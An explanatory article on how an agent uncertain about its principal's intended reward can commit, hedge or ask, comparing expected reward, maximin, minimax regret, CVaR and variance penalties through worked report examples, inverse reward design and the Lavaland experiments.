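# When an agent should hedge across reward hypotheses instead of finding out which one is true

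## The choice between hedging and asking

An agent that acts on someone's behalf, whether a human assistant or software, rarely knows exactly what that person wants. It can hedge by choosing a course of action that turns out tolerably well under every plausible interpretation of the person's wishes. Or it can find out which interpretation is right by asking the person or watching them do the task once, which takes time and attention. Statisticians worked out the basic trade-off in the 1950s and 1960s, when they studied whether to run another experiment before deciding. The same trade-off came up again in artificial intelligence when researchers began building systems that have to learn their objective from people.

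### Reward functions and policies

A *reward function* is a rule that gives a number to each situation or action, so that higher totals mean better behaviour. A delivery robot might earn 10 for reaching the right door and lose 1 for every step through a flower bed. A *policy* is a rule that says what the agent does in each situation. The usual framework for combining them is the *Markov decision process*. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) defines it as a set of states, a set of actions, a probability distribution over the next state given the current state and action, a reward function, and a horizon, which is the number of steps the agent plans for. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action, not on how the agent got there. Some versions have no last step and multiply later rewards by a discount factor below 1, which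 keeps the total finite.

The value of a policy $\pi$ under a reward function $r$, written $V_r(\pi)$, is the total reward the agent can expect from following $\pi$. The optimal policy for $r$ is the one with the highest value. Given $r$, finding that policy requires only computation, though often a lot of it. The framework does not specify where $r$ comes from.

When an agent acts for a person or group (its *principal*), the right $r$ is the *intended reward*, the function that captures what the principal wants. The agent usually has only *reward hypotheses*, which are candidates for the intended reward that the evidence has not ruled out.

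### Why several hypotheses survive

Instructions leave things out, even when people try to write a full reward function. Regan and Boutilier (2009), in *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes*, explain that most people can say which of two outcomes is better but find it very hard to say exactly how much better. A decision process needs such a number for every pair of state and action. People may also confuse the value of a situation in itself with the value of the situations it leads to. Everyday requests are even less specific. Jang and Kim (2026), in *AQuA*, a collection of ambiguous questions about photographs, give the example of someone asking "What is this player doing right now?" about a picture of two baseball players, one running and one fielding, when the wording doesn't indicate which player they mean.

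A written reward function can also be a *proxy*, a stand-in that differs from the intended reward without anyone noticing. In *Inverse Reward Design*, an engineer, Alice, wants a robot to reach a target quickly and to prefer dirt paths to grass. Her reward function works on maps that contain only dirt and grass, but it doesn't penalise lava, so when the robot meets lava it drives straight through. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues argue that the robot should treat her function as evidence about what she wants, and take into account that she wrote it for maps without lava. On those maps, a function that penalises lava and one that ignores it lead to the same behaviour, so both are still possible hypotheses when the robot meets lava.

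Watching the principal do the task only partly identifies the reward function, because many reward functions can make the same behaviour optimal. A function that gives zero to everything, for example, makes all behaviour optimal. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) shows the effect on a small grid with more than one area of high reward. A demonstrator who simply does the task well walks to the best spot and stays there, so the robot learns little beyond where that spot is. If the demonstrator takes a detour through another good area, they give up some reward but teach the robot much more. Over 500 randomly drawn reward functions, the robot did better on every measure in the paper after demonstrations meant to teach.

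### Sets, probabilities and regret

An agent can keep track of its hypotheses in two ways. A *feasible set* contains every reward hypothesis consistent with the evidence, without assigning probabilities to them. Regan and Boutilier use feasible sets. The user starts with an upper and a lower bound on each reward, and each answer tightens one of the bounds. A *posterior* gives each hypothesis a probability based on the evidence. The lava robot needs a posterior, and gets it by assuming that the better a reward function's resulting behaviour serves Alice's real wishes on the maps she had in mind, the more likely she is to write that function.

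With a feasible set, the agent can work out the worst that might happen under each policy, but not what will happen on average. To compute averages it needs a posterior, which requires a *prior*, a set of starting probabilities that somebody has to choose and may choose badly.

*Regret* is the value lost under a given reward function by following one policy instead of the best policy for that function:

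$$\text{Regret}(\pi, r) = \max_{\pi'} V_r(\pi') - V_r(\pi).$$

Regret is zero when $\pi$ is optimal for $r$ and positive otherwise. A policy can have low regret without having high value. If the best available policy scores 2 under some reward function, any policy that scores 2 has no regret, even if 2 is a poor outcome.

A *query* is any act that uses time, effort or other resources to get evidence about the intended reward, such as a question, a comparison or a request for a demonstration. Regan and Boutilier ask the user yes-or-no questions of the form "is the reward for this action in this state at least $b$?"

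### Commit, hedge or resolve

An agent with several reward hypotheses can *commit* to one of them, usually the most likely, and follow the best policy for it. It can *hedge* by choosing a policy for its performance across several hypotheses, without settling which is true. Or it can spend resources to *resolve* the question, gathering evidence until the remaining hypotheses agree closely enough on what to do. Resolving can stop well short of certainty, because the agent need not distinguish between two reward functions that recommend the same action. The agent can also combine these options, for example by asking one question and then hedging across the hypotheses that remain.

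Jang and Kim sort their picture questions in nearly this way. The best reply is a direct answer when context makes the meaning plain, a list covering every plausible reading when there are two or three, and a request for clarification when there are many. They then showed 200 of the items to human annotators and asked which reply fitted. The annotators' majority choice matched the dataset's label for 98 of the 100 questions with a plain meaning, but for only 32 of the 50 labelled for listing the readings and 32 of the 50 labelled for asking. Much of the disagreement came from scenes with three or four candidates, so the boundary between hedging and asking seems unclear even to people who can see the picture.

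The language models they tested mostly committed to one answer. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, both from 2025, tended to pick one object and answer confidently. Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a small open model, chose the expected strategy for 97% of the unambiguous questions but for under 1% of those that called for clarification. More reasoning does not seem to fix this by itself. In *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026) gave newer models ambiguous text questions and found that they generally sought less clarification at higher reasoning effort.

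### The report example

A user asks an agent for "a report". Hypothesis H1 is that the user wants a short summary, and H2 is that the user wants a full technical report. Each has probability 1/2. The agent can write the summary, the full report, or the full report with a one-page summary at the front. It can also ask the user, which lowers its reward by $c$. The table covers the case where the user answers clearly and truthfully.

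| What the agent does | Score under H1 | Score under H2 | Expected score | Regret under H1 | Regret under H2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writes a short summary | 10 | −10 | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| Writes a long report | −10 | 10 | 0 | 20 | 0 |
| Writes a long report with a one-page summary | 6 | 6 | 6 | 4 | 4 |
| Asks, then writes what the user wants | 10 − c | 10 − c | 10 − c | c | c |

If the agent doesn't ask the question, the short summary has an expected score of ½ × 10 + ½ × (−10) = 0, and so does the long report. The combined report scores ½ × 6 + ½ × 6 = 6, so it is the best choice, even though it isn't optimal under either hypothesis. A user who wants a summary would prefer the summary alone, and a user who wants the technical report would prefer it without the extra page. An agent that guesses the reward function and then optimizes for that guess will therefore never write the combined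 report, however carefully it guesses. Choosing between short and long by coin toss doesn't help either, because the expected score is still 0.

The combined report remains the best of the three when the odds are uneven, as long as the probability $p$ of H1 is between 0.2 and 0.8. The short summary has an expected score of $20p - 10$, which exceeds the combined report's 6 only when $p$ is above 0.8. By symmetry, the long report scores above 6 only when $p$ is below 0.2.

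Hedging depends on there being a decent compromise. If the combined report had scored −1 under both hypotheses because everyone hated it, a blind guess would have been better. Some requests have no compromise. A user who says "get rid of the old file" may mean the archive or the draft, and deleting half of each would be wrong in either case.

The 2016 paper by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues contains a similar example. A robot can make 90 paperclips, 90 staples, or 50 of each, and a number $\theta$ between 0 and 1 represents how much its principal cares about paperclips relative to staples. If every $\theta$ is equally likely, making only paperclips or only staples has an expected value of 45, while making 50 of each has an expected value of 50. The example differs slightly from the report's because the mixed batch is the best option, not a compromise, for principals whose $\theta$ lies between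 4/9 and 5/9. It also shows how evidence can end the need to hedge. Suppose the robot first sees the human make two staples, and knows that the human does this only when $\theta$ is below 1/3. The average $\theta$ is now 1/6 and a batch of 90 staples has an expected value of 75, so the robot should make staples even though it still does not know $\theta$.

People seem to make this trade-off roughly as the table suggests. In *Act or Clarify?*, Tsvilodub, Mulligan and colleagues (2026) had 125 participants imagine situations such as a customer asking a bartender what drinks there are. The bartender can list only the soft drinks, only the cocktails, or everything, or ask what the customer is after. In their model the right short list is worth 1, the wrong one 0, and the full list $1 - \delta$, where $\delta$ is the penalty for going through everything. Adding 10 to each score in the report example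 and dividing by 20 puts it on the same scale, where the combined report is worth 0.8 and $\delta$ is 0.2. Uncertainty about the customer's taste made participants more likely to list everything when there were two drinks of each kind, and more likely to ask when there were four. Because the scenes were imagined and came with four ready-made replies, the experiment is better evidence that people respond to the penalty for hedging than of how often real bartenders ask.

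### Origins

The definition of regret above comes from statistics. In *The Foundations of Statistics*, first published in 1954, Savage (1972) called it "loss" and defined it as what a person could have gained by acting with certain knowledge of the facts, minus what they gain from the act they chose. Some colleagues already said "regret", but Savage found the word too "charged with emotion" and misleading, since it suggests that the person eventually learns what they missed. The book also contains an early version of the choice between acting and asking. Of three coins, one differs in denomination from the other two, and a person must say whether the odd one is a penny or a dime. The penalty for a wrong guess is 8, and the fee for looking at one coin is 1. Guessing by the toss of a fair coin loses 4 on average. Inspecting a coin at random and naming the opposite denomination is wrong a third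 of the time, so the average loss is 1 + 8/3, or about 3.67, slightly less than from guessing.

Howard Raiffa and Robert Schlaifer developed a general theory of such comparisons in *Applied Statistical Decision Theory* (1961). It measures how much better a person can expect to decide after seeing the evidence than before. In *The Early Statistical Years*, Fienberg (2008) credits the book with a tremendous impact on the revival of Bayesian statistics. Ronald Howard's article *Information Value Theory* followed in 1966. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues drew on both works to define the value of a question in their clarification method.

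In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell set out to recover a reward function from observed optimal behaviour. They described the whole set of reward functions that fit a given policy, and identified the size of that set, which they called degeneracy, as a key difficulty. They then used a rule of thumb to select one function from the set, which amounts to committing to a single hypothesis.

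Hadfield-Menell and colleagues changed the set-up in 2016 to what researchers now call an *assistance game*, in which a human and a robot cooperate under a shared reward function that only the human knows. The robot starts from a prior over reward functions, watches what the human does, and receives the same reward as the human. This gives the robot a reason to learn and the human a reason to teach, though the rules require neither. Alan Fern and co-authors had earlier studied a related model, the hidden-goal decision process, but they treated the human as part of the environment, which leaves out the human's reason to teach.

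The game's optimal solution assumes that human and robot can agree on their policies beforehand, which the 2016 paper itself calls infeasible in reality. For years researchers also simplified the game by solving only small cases, with around ten possible reward functions or fewer. *AssistanceZero* (2025) raised the number to roughly $10^{400}$, which the paper describes as closer to the range of goals real people bring to an assistant.

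## Rules for acting while several reward functions remain possible

In the report example, all the usual rules for hedging select the long report with a one-page summary. Two changes to the example make them select different options. The evidence now favours the full technical report, so H2 has probability 0.9 and H1 only 0.05. The remaining 0.05 goes to a new hypothesis, H3, that the user wanted slides, which the agent can't make. If H3 is true, any document will disappoint the user, though a short text is the easiest to turn into slides.

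| What the agent writes | Score under H1 (summary, 0.05) | Score under H2 (full report, 0.9) | Score under H3 (slides, 0.05) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short summary | 10 | −10 | −11 |
| Long report | −10 | 10 | −15 |
| Long report with a one-page summary | 6 | 6 | −12 |

### The rules applied to one case

Write $p_i$ for the probability of reward hypothesis $r_i$. The rule of *highest expected reward* picks the policy with the largest

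$$\mathbb{E}[V_r(\pi)] = \sum_i p_i V_{r_i}(\pi).$$

It chooses the long report, which is right nine times out of ten.

*Maximin* ignores the probabilities and picks the policy whose lowest value, $\min_i V_{r_i}(\pi)$, is highest. Every document has its lowest value under H3, so maximin compares only those values and picks the short summary, which beats the combined report by one point. Under H2, by far the most likely hypothesis, the short summary scores 16 points lower than the combined report.

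*Minimax regret* picks the policy whose largest regret, $\max_i \text{Regret}(\pi, r_i)$, is smallest. The best available score under H3 is −11, so a score of −12 there gives a regret of only 1. The combined report's regret is never more than 4, while each of the others can have a regret of 20.

The *percentile* rule, also known as value at risk, fixes a probability $1-\varepsilon$ and ranks policies by the score that each reaches with at least that probability:

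$$\max\{\,y : P(V_r(\pi) \ge y) \ge 1-\varepsilon\,\}.$$

At 90%, the rule chooses the long report, which has exactly a 90% chance of scoring 10. It ignores the other 10%, so it would make the same choice even if the long report scored −15,000 under H3. At 95% the rule switches to the combined report, and at 99% to the short summary.

*Conditional value at risk* (CVaR) repairs this by averaging over the bad cases. For a tail share $\alpha$, it is the mean score over the worst $\alpha$ of the probability, or in a formula

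$$\text{CVaR}_\alpha(\pi) = \max_y \Big\{ y - \frac{1}{\alpha}\sum_i p_i \max\big(0,\, y - V_{r_i}(\pi)\big)\Big\}.$$

The worst tenth for the long report is half H3 and half H1, with an average of −12.5. For the combined report it is half H3 and half H2, with an average of −3.

Finally, an agent can subtract a *variance penalty* and maximise $\mathbb{E}[V_r(\pi)] - k\,\text{Var}[V_r(\pi)]$, where $k$ sets how much it dislikes spread.

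| Rule | Short summary | Long report | Long report with summary | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected reward | −9.05 | 7.75 | 5.10 | Long report |
| Maximin (worst score) | −11 | −15 | −12 | Short summary |
| Minimax regret (largest regret) | 20 | 20 | 4 | Long report with summary |
| Percentile, 90% | −10 | 10 | 6 | Long report |
| CVaR, worst 10% | −10.5 | −12.5 | −3 | Long report with summary |
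| Expected reward − 0.1 × variance | −10.96 | 3.13 | 3.56 | Long report with summary |

CVaR spans the first two rows, since it equals the expected reward when the tail share is 100% and becomes maximin when the share is very small. In this case the choice is the short summary for tail shares below about 5.3%, the combined report from there to about 34%, and the long report above that. *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (Brown et al., 2020) maximises $\lambda$ times the expected performance plus $(1-\lambda)$ times the CVaR. With a 10% tail, the long report is chosen here only when $\lambda$ is above 0.78. In the paper's tests, the mixture did better overall than a maximin method and a risk-neutral one. A linear program finds the best policy when states and actions are discrete and the dynamics are known. *Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*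 (2021) extends the method to continuous problems with unknown dynamics.

Unlike CVaR, the variance penalty has the defect of penalizing values above the mean as much as values below it. For example, a policy worth either 6 or 26, with equal probability, is never worse than one worth 6 under every hypothesis. But its mean is 16 and its variance is 100, so with $k = 0.2$ it scores $16 - 0.2 \times 100 = -4$, and the rule rejects it in favor of the other policy, which scores 6.

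Maximin and minimax regret can also recommend tossing a coin, which an agent maximising expected reward never needs to do. In the original example with only H1 and H2, and without the combined report, choosing either document can lead to a score of −10 and a regret of 20. Choosing between them with a fair coin gives an expected score of 0 and an expected regret of 10, whichever hypothesis is true. *Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding* (2025) derives the same pattern for the choice between giving a treatment and withholding it. The minimax-regret policy is deterministic if the evidence settles which is better, but if either could be better, it randomises to balance the two possible mistakes. Randomising may be hard to defend in practice. In *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, Grand-Clément (2026) points out that it leaves part of the decision to a random number generator, and wonders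 how one would explain that to practitioners.

### Why expected reward reduces to the mean reward function

An agent that maximises expected reward, and can learn nothing more about which hypothesis is true, behaves exactly like an agent that is certain of a single reward function, the average of the hypotheses. The proof is short. Let $f^\pi(s,a)$ be the *visitation frequency* of a policy, meaning how often it takes action $a$ in state $s$, with later visits discounted. The value of the policy is each reward times how often the agent collects it:

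$$V_r(\pi) = \sum_{s,a} f^\pi(s,a)\, r(s,a).$$

The frequencies depend on the policy and on how the world responds, but not on which reward hypothesis is true. So the average over hypotheses can move inside the sum:

$$\sum_i p_i V_{r_i}(\pi) = \sum_{s,a} f^\pi(s,a) \sum_i p_i r_i(s,a) = V_{\bar r}(\pi), \qquad \bar r = \sum_i p_i r_i.$$

This holds for every policy, so the two agents rank all policies identically. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) proves a general version for continuous states and any distribution over reward functions, provided total rewards are bounded. It credits Ramachandran and Amir (2007) with the original result for finite problems.

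The argument fails when the agent can still learn, because it treats $f^\pi$ as the same under every hypothesis. An agent that asks its question and then writes what the user wants produces a summary under H1 and a technical report under H2. Its visitation frequencies therefore differ between the hypotheses and can no longer be factored out of the average.

If an agent will learn nothing more about the reward, its behaviour doesn't reveal its uncertainty. In the original report example, the mean reward function is the column of expected scores, and the combined report scores highest. An agent that had never considered H1 or H2 and was sure that users like combined reports would also choose the combined report. So the mean reward function is enough to produce hedging, but not caution as such.

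Suppose a robot that maximizes expected reward thinks that crossing a cell of lava is worth either +5 or −5, with equal probability. The mean is 0, so the robot drives across as if the lava weren't there. Now suppose that crossing is worth 0 with probability 0.9 and −100 with probability 0.1. The mean is −10, and if each step is worth −1, the robot will take a detour of up to ten extra steps to avoid one cell. The large possible loss makes it careful. A risk-averse rule such as maximin would make the robot careful in the first case too, because maximin treats the lava as worth −5. A designer who wants a cautious agent therefore has to include serious losses among the hypotheses, with enough probability to matter, or use a rule other than expected reward.

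Many learned systems average in this way without explicitly listing the hypotheses. A model trained to predict rewards with the smallest squared error learns the mean reward given its input, and *Supervised Reward Inference* shows that its method converges to this mean as the data grow. In one experiment, a simulated robot arm had to pick up an object and place it at a goal after seeing only gestures that reached towards the goal. On a scale where 0 is the starting distance from the goal and 1 is the goal, policies trained on the inferred reward reached 0.82, compared with 0.90 for policies trained on the true reward. Most failures occurred where the labelled data didn't cover the states a policy might visit. There the model sometimes inferred rewards with false peaks that a policy could exploit, and an agent given only the average can't tell from it that the estimate is unreliable.

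### Acts that are best under no hypothesis

The agent knows in advance that the combined report isn't the best option under any of its three hypotheses. Someone might object that an agent should never choose an act that is certain to fall short of the best one. The philosopher Frank Jackson published a case in 1991 that tests this principle, and Donald Regan had described a similar one in 1980. In Jackson's version, quoted in Spelman's *Moral Obligation, Evidence, and Belief* (2017), a physician named Jill has a patient with a minor but not trivial skin complaint. Drug A will very likely relieve it without curing it completely. One of drugs B and C will cure it completely and the other will kill the patient, but Jill can't tell which is which.

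Smith (2011), in *The “Prospective View” of Obligation*, uses the philosopher Michael Zimmerman's figures for the case: 50 for a complete cure, 40 for a partial one and −100 for death. Drug A has an expected value of 40, and B and C have −25 each. The largest possible regret is 10 for drug A and 150 for either of the others. Jill would choose A under every rule in the last table, but the objector's principle excludes it and leaves her with two drugs that each have an even chance of killing her patient.

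The principle is also oddly sensitive to small changes in the evidence. If there were a one-in-ten-thousand chance that drug A is the complete cure and the other two both kill, drug A would be best under one hypothesis, so the principle would permit it, though Jill's situation would hardly have changed. Smith makes a similar point about Zimmerman's claim that a conscientious person never does what she believes to be wrong. Zimmerman allows her to risk acting wrongly, and Smith sees no reason why a 0.99998 chance of acting wrongly should be acceptable if certainty is not.

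The case is consistent with a weaker principle, that an agent should reject an act if some other act, or some random mixture of acts, does better under every hypothesis. Choosing between B and C by coin toss has an expected reward of −25 whichever of them is the cure. If partial relief were worth −30, the coin toss would do better than drug A under both hypotheses, and Jill should not prescribe A. Because partial relief is worth 40, no act or mixture does better than A under both hypotheses. Drug A is also the best act for the mean of the two reward functions, even though it is not the best act for either function alone.

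Jackson used the case to argue against the view that what a person ought to do depends on the actual consequences, which implies that Jill would be wrong to prescribe drug A. Defenders of that view reply that "should" has more than one sense. If a better-informed doctor later tells Jill that B was the cure, she can truthfully say that she should have prescribed B. Peter Graham agrees that Jill should prescribe A, but takes this "should" to be pragmatic, not moral. Spelman answers that Jill would never say she had violated a moral obligation by prescribing A, though none of them disputes that A is the drug she should prescribe.

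The case doesn't show that expected reward is the right rule, since the other rules give the same answer. Smith illustrates this with a second physician, Harry, whose patient has a tremor. Harry knows the possible outcomes of his three options but not their probabilities. The worst outcome is −30 if he does nothing, −110 with one treatment and −160 with the other. A reliable colleague has told him that doing nothing does not maximise expected value. Smith finds it credible that a conscientious doctor would do nothing anyway. The reasoning that led Jill to reject the drug that is in fact best would then lead Harry to reject maximising expected value in favour of minimising the worst possible loss. Smith considers that conclusion wild, and infers that this kind of argument can't single out any rule as correct.

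### Computing minimax regret

Harry's predicament, in which the possibilities are known and their probabilities are not, is the one that Regan and Boutilier address for reward functions. Their method starts by replacing policies with visitation frequencies. In place of $\pi$, the unknown is a list $\mathbf{f}$ with one number for each pair of state and action. A list is valid if the discounted visits to each state $s'$ add up to the chance of starting there plus the discounted chance of arriving from elsewhere:

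$$\sum_{a} f(s',a) = \alpha(s') + \gamma \sum_{s,a} P(s' \mid s,a)\, f(s,a),$$

where $\alpha$ is the starting distribution, $\gamma$ the discount factor and $P$ the transition probabilities. The value of a policy is the product $\mathbf{r}\cdot\mathbf{f}$, and dividing $f(s,a)$ by the total for state $s$ recovers the probability of each action. Both the constraints and the value are linear, which suits standard optimisation software.

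The method then defines minimax regret in three layers, with $\mathcal{F}$ for the valid frequencies and $\mathcal{R}$ for the feasible set:

$$R(\mathbf{f},\mathbf{r}) = \max_{\mathbf{g}\in\mathcal{F}} \mathbf{r}\cdot\mathbf{g} - \mathbf{r}\cdot\mathbf{f}, \qquad MR(\mathbf{f}) = \max_{\mathbf{r}\in\mathcal{R}} R(\mathbf{f},\mathbf{r}), \qquad MMR = \min_{\mathbf{f}\in\mathcal{F}} MR(\mathbf{f}).$$

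The first is a policy's regret under one reward function. The second is the largest regret that an imaginary adversary can cause by choosing a reward function $\mathbf{r}$ and a rival policy $\mathbf{g}$ after seeing the agent's policy $\mathbf{f}$. In the third, the agent chooses $\mathbf{f}$ to minimize that largest regret.

Written as a single optimisation program, the task is to minimise a number $\delta$ such that $\mathbf{r}\cdot\mathbf{g} - \mathbf{r}\cdot\mathbf{f} \le \delta$ for every feasible reward function $\mathbf{r}$ and every rival policy $\mathbf{g}$. This gives infinitely many constraints. If the bounds on the rewards are linear, the feasible set is a solid with flat faces, and the adversary's best choice always lies at one of its corners. Considering only the corners still leaves a very large number of constraints. In the small random problems that Regan and Boutilier tested,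 with ten states and five actions, an upper and a lower bound on each of the 50 rewards gives $2^{50}$ corners, about a thousand trillion.

*Constraint generation* avoids listing every possible adversary move, where a move consists of a reward function and a rival policy. A *master problem* finds the best policy against a short list of these moves. A *subproblem* then searches the whole feasible set for the move that causes this policy the greatest loss. If that loss is larger than the policy's greatest loss against the moves already listed, the new move joins the list and the procedure repeats. Otherwise, the policy is optimal.

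The three-hypothesis report case takes two rounds. The list starts with one move, H2 with the long report as the rival. The master problem returns the long report, with a regret of 0. The subproblem then returns H1, under which the short summary beats the long report by 20. With both moves on the list, the best policy is the combined report, with a regret of 4 under both H1 and H2. No hypothesis gives the combined report a regret above 4, so the procedure stops without adding H3 to the list.

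The subproblem takes the most computation because the adversary chooses both the reward function and the rival policy, and the objective multiplies the two. Regan and Boutilier solve it as a mixed-integer program with a yes-or-no variable for every pair of state and action, which is practical only for small problems. Dropping the yes-or-no requirement makes it much faster, and the resulting error in minimax regret averaged well under 10%. The gap between master problem and subproblem also shrinks quickly in the first rounds, so a user who accepts an approximate answer can stop early.

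Oh and Kim (2012), in *A Geometric Traversal Algorithm for Reward-Uncertain MDPs*, report that computing the minimax-regret policy is NP-hard, so no known method is fast on every large problem. The rival policy the adversary picks is always optimal for some feasible reward function, so their algorithm lists the policies that have this property. Each is optimal throughout a region of the feasible set, and the algorithm finds them by moving between regions that share a boundary. It ran orders of magnitude faster than an earlier method by Regan and Boutilier, though the number of regions can be very large. *Optimizing Minimax Regret in Uncertain MDPs with Small Sets of Policies* (2026) applies minimax regret to a finite list of decision processes that may differ in their transitions and starting states as well as their rewards. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) sets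 up a similar game over training levels, in which the adversary picks the mix of levels that maximizes the agent's expected regret. Its approximate versions allow both the agent and the adversary to play suboptimally.

### Why regret is less pessimistic than maximin

Maximin takes less computation than minimax regret, and Regan and Boutilier needed only a pair of linear programs for it. But it produces more conservative policies, because it judges a policy by its score under the worst reward function, even if every other policy scores just as badly there. Regret counts a low score against a policy only if another policy would have done better under the same reward function. In the report case, the score under H3 is low whatever the agent writes, so H3 largely determines the maximin choice but barely affects the regret. A minimax regret of 4 also guarantees that no policy beats the chosen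 one by more than 4 in expected value, whichever feasible reward function is true.

*Producing Policy Recommendations* (2026), a review of how researchers turn data into advice for governments, says minimax regret has been the most used criterion in the theory of policy choice since economist Charles Manski's 2004 work. The review acknowledges that regret has no obvious concrete meaning, and suggests interpreting worst-case regret as the most compensation a policymaker might have to pay.

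Regret has its own weakness because it depends on what else the agent could have done. Suppose the agent learns to make slides, which score 20 under H3 and −25 under H1 and H2. At these odds they are a terrible choice, and minimax regret doesn't select them. But their availability raises the combined report's regret under H3 from 1 to 32, and the short summary's from 0 to 31. If the agent has to pick one option outright, minimax regret now switches from the combined report to the short summary, even though the agent never makes slides. This can't happen with maximin or expected reward, because they score each policy independently of the alternatives.

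### Inverse reward design and Lavaland

Several of these rules need a posterior. In inverse reward design, the method behind Alice's lava robot, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compute one by turning their assumption about how designers write reward functions into a formula. A path $\xi$ has features $\phi(\xi)$, such as how many cells of each terrain it crosses, and its reward is a weighted sum of them. If $\tilde w$ are the weights the designer wrote, $w^*$ the intended weights and $\tilde M$ the training environment, then

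$$P(\tilde w \mid w^*, \tilde M) \propto \exp\!\big(\beta\, \mathbb{E}[\,w^{*\top}\phi(\xi) \mid \xi \sim \pi(\cdot \mid \tilde w, \tilde M)\,]\big).$$

The number $\beta$ expresses how skilled the designer is. At zero the written function says nothing about the intended one, and at high values the designer almost always writes a function that works well in training. Bayes' rule then turns this into a posterior over the intended weights:

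$$P(w^* = w \mid \tilde w, \tilde M) \propto \frac{\exp(\beta\, w^\top \tilde\phi)}{\tilde Z(w)}\, P(w),$$

where $\tilde\phi$ holds the average features of the paths that the written weights produce in training, and $P(w)$ is the prior. If the training map has no lava, the lava entry in $\tilde\phi$ is zero, so the lava weight drops out of the product and the robot is left with whatever its prior implied about lava.

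The term $\tilde Z(w)$ is difficult to compute because it sums the same exponential over every function the designer might have written, and the robot must solve a separate planning problem for each one. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues try two shortcuts. In the first, the robot sums over a random sample of possible functions. In the second, it treats the written function as if it were $\beta$ demonstrations of good behaviour on the training map and infers the weights from those.

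In "Inverse Reward Design", the robot draws a set of weight vectors from the posterior and plans by applying maximin to them. Maximizing expected reward would amount to planning with the mean reward function, which ignores the uncertainty. The robot takes the worst case separately for each step of the path. This is more pessimistic than taking one worst case for the whole path, because a different reward function can be the worst at every step. Regan and Boutilier had denied their adversary this freedom because it gave the adversary too much power. In Lavaland, the per-step version worked substantially better, probably because the alternative needs a single sampled vector that is pessimistic about every terrain at once. The outcome also depends on which situation counts as zero reward.

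Lavaland is a grid world in which the robot moves in four directions over dirt, grass, lava and target cells. The training map was 70% dirt and 30% grass, and the test map was 66.5% dirt, 28.5% grass and 5% lava. The experiment compared the share of runs in which the robot entered lava with the share for a robot that took the written reward function literally.

In the first version, the robot could recognise lava, but the designer hadn't thought about it. In the second, the robot had two sets of sensors that gave matching readings in training, but at test time lava looked like the target to one set and like grass to the other. In two harder versions, the robot had only 50 raw measurements per cell and no label for lava. The intended scores in these versions were 1 for the target, 0.1 for dirt and −0.2 for grass. The designer either fitted a reward function directly to the measurements or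 first trained a classifier to recognise the three familiar terrains.

Inverse reward design reduced lava entries in the first two versions, and the results were similar in the third, where the reward was fitted to raw measurements. The classifier version was far harder for every method. The classifier had labels for only three terrains, so it had to give lava one of them, and on most maps it had a fair chance of labeling at least one lava cell as the target.

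The experiment tests the posterior and maximin planning only in combination, because it includes no robot that holds the same posterior but maximises expected reward. The mean-reward result implies that such a robot would treat recognisable lava as harmless whenever its prior over lava's reward had a mean of zero, so the planning rule was probably essential to the success. The measure also gives a perfect score for avoiding everything unfamiliar, and the paper notes that the tested robot would avoid a pot of gold just as it avoids lava.

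*Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023) built on this method and let the experimenter choose between planning with the worst sampled reward in each state and planning with the mean reward minus a variance penalty. In *Risk Averse Bayesian Reward Learning for Autonomous Navigation from Human Demonstration* (2021), Ellis, Wigness and colleagues learned a posterior from demonstrations and collapsed it into one reward function before deployment, so that the robot would not have to plan with many while driving. They gave the lowest weight on the scale to any terrain whose weight was still very uncertain, and gave every other terrain its mean weight. In a simulated village with grass, asphalt and mud, the robot avoided the dangerous terrain completely in two of three test scenarios, and spent less time on it than robots using related methods in all three. They judged this result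 together with the length of the route, since longer detours take more energy and time.

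## Why reward hypotheses need a common scale and zero point

Expected reward, minimax regret and maximin all compare numbers that come from different reward functions. Averaging a score of 10 under H1 with a score of −10 under H2 makes sense only if a point is worth the same under both hypotheses, and the evidence may not settle whether it is. Multiplying a reward function by a positive number, or adding a constant to the total score of every policy, leaves its ranking of policies unchanged. A user who wants the best policy therefore behaves the same way before and after such a change, but an agent that hedges may choose a different policy.

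In the original report example, H1 and H2 are equally likely. If every score under H2 is multiplied by 10, a user who wants the full technical report still likes the long report best, then the combined report, then the short summary. But these options now score 100, 60 and −100 under H2, so their expected scores become 45, 33 and −45, and their largest regrets become 20, 40 and 200. Both rules now select the long report, though the agent has learned nothing new about the user.

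The expected-reward choice switches once the multiplier passes 4, and the minimax-regret choice switches once it passes 5. For expected reward, multiplying H2's scores by 10 at even odds leads to the same choice as keeping the original scores and raising the probability of H2 to 10/11. That choice depends only on the product of probability and scale, so a mistake about the scale can do as much harm as a mistake about the odds.

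### What each rule depends on

Suppose the agent replaces each value $V_{r_i}(\pi)$ with $a_i V_{r_i}(\pi) + b_i$, where $a_i$ is positive. The expected reward, the regret under $r_i$ and the worst score become

$$\sum_i p_i a_i V_{r_i}(\pi) + \sum_i p_i b_i, \qquad a_i\,\text{Regret}(\pi, r_i), \qquad \min_i \big(a_i V_{r_i}(\pi) + b_i\big).$$

The constants $b_i$ add the same amount to every policy's expected reward, so they can't affect which policy maximizes it. They also cancel out of regret, because they shift the values of the best policy and the chosen policy equally. The multipliers $a_i$ affect both expected reward and regret. Maximin depends on both the multipliers and the constants.

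| Change to the scores | Expected reward | Minimax regret | Maximin |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Combined report | Combined report | Combined report |
| Multiply H2 by 10 | Long report | Long report | Combined report |
| Subtract 30 from H2 | Combined report | Combined report | Long report |
| Add 20 to both, then multiply H2 by 10 | Long report | Long report | Short summary |

Subtracting 30 gives every document its lowest score under H2, so maximin picks the best document for H2. Multiplying H2 by 10 doesn't change maximin's choice in the second row, because the multiplication can't change a score's sign and only the combined report scores above zero under both hypotheses, while each of the others scores below zero under one of them. When every score is positive, as in the last row, the same multiplication leaves every document's lowest score under H1, and maximin picks the short summary.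 Inflating H2 therefore moves maximin away from the best document for H2, but moves the other two rules towards it.

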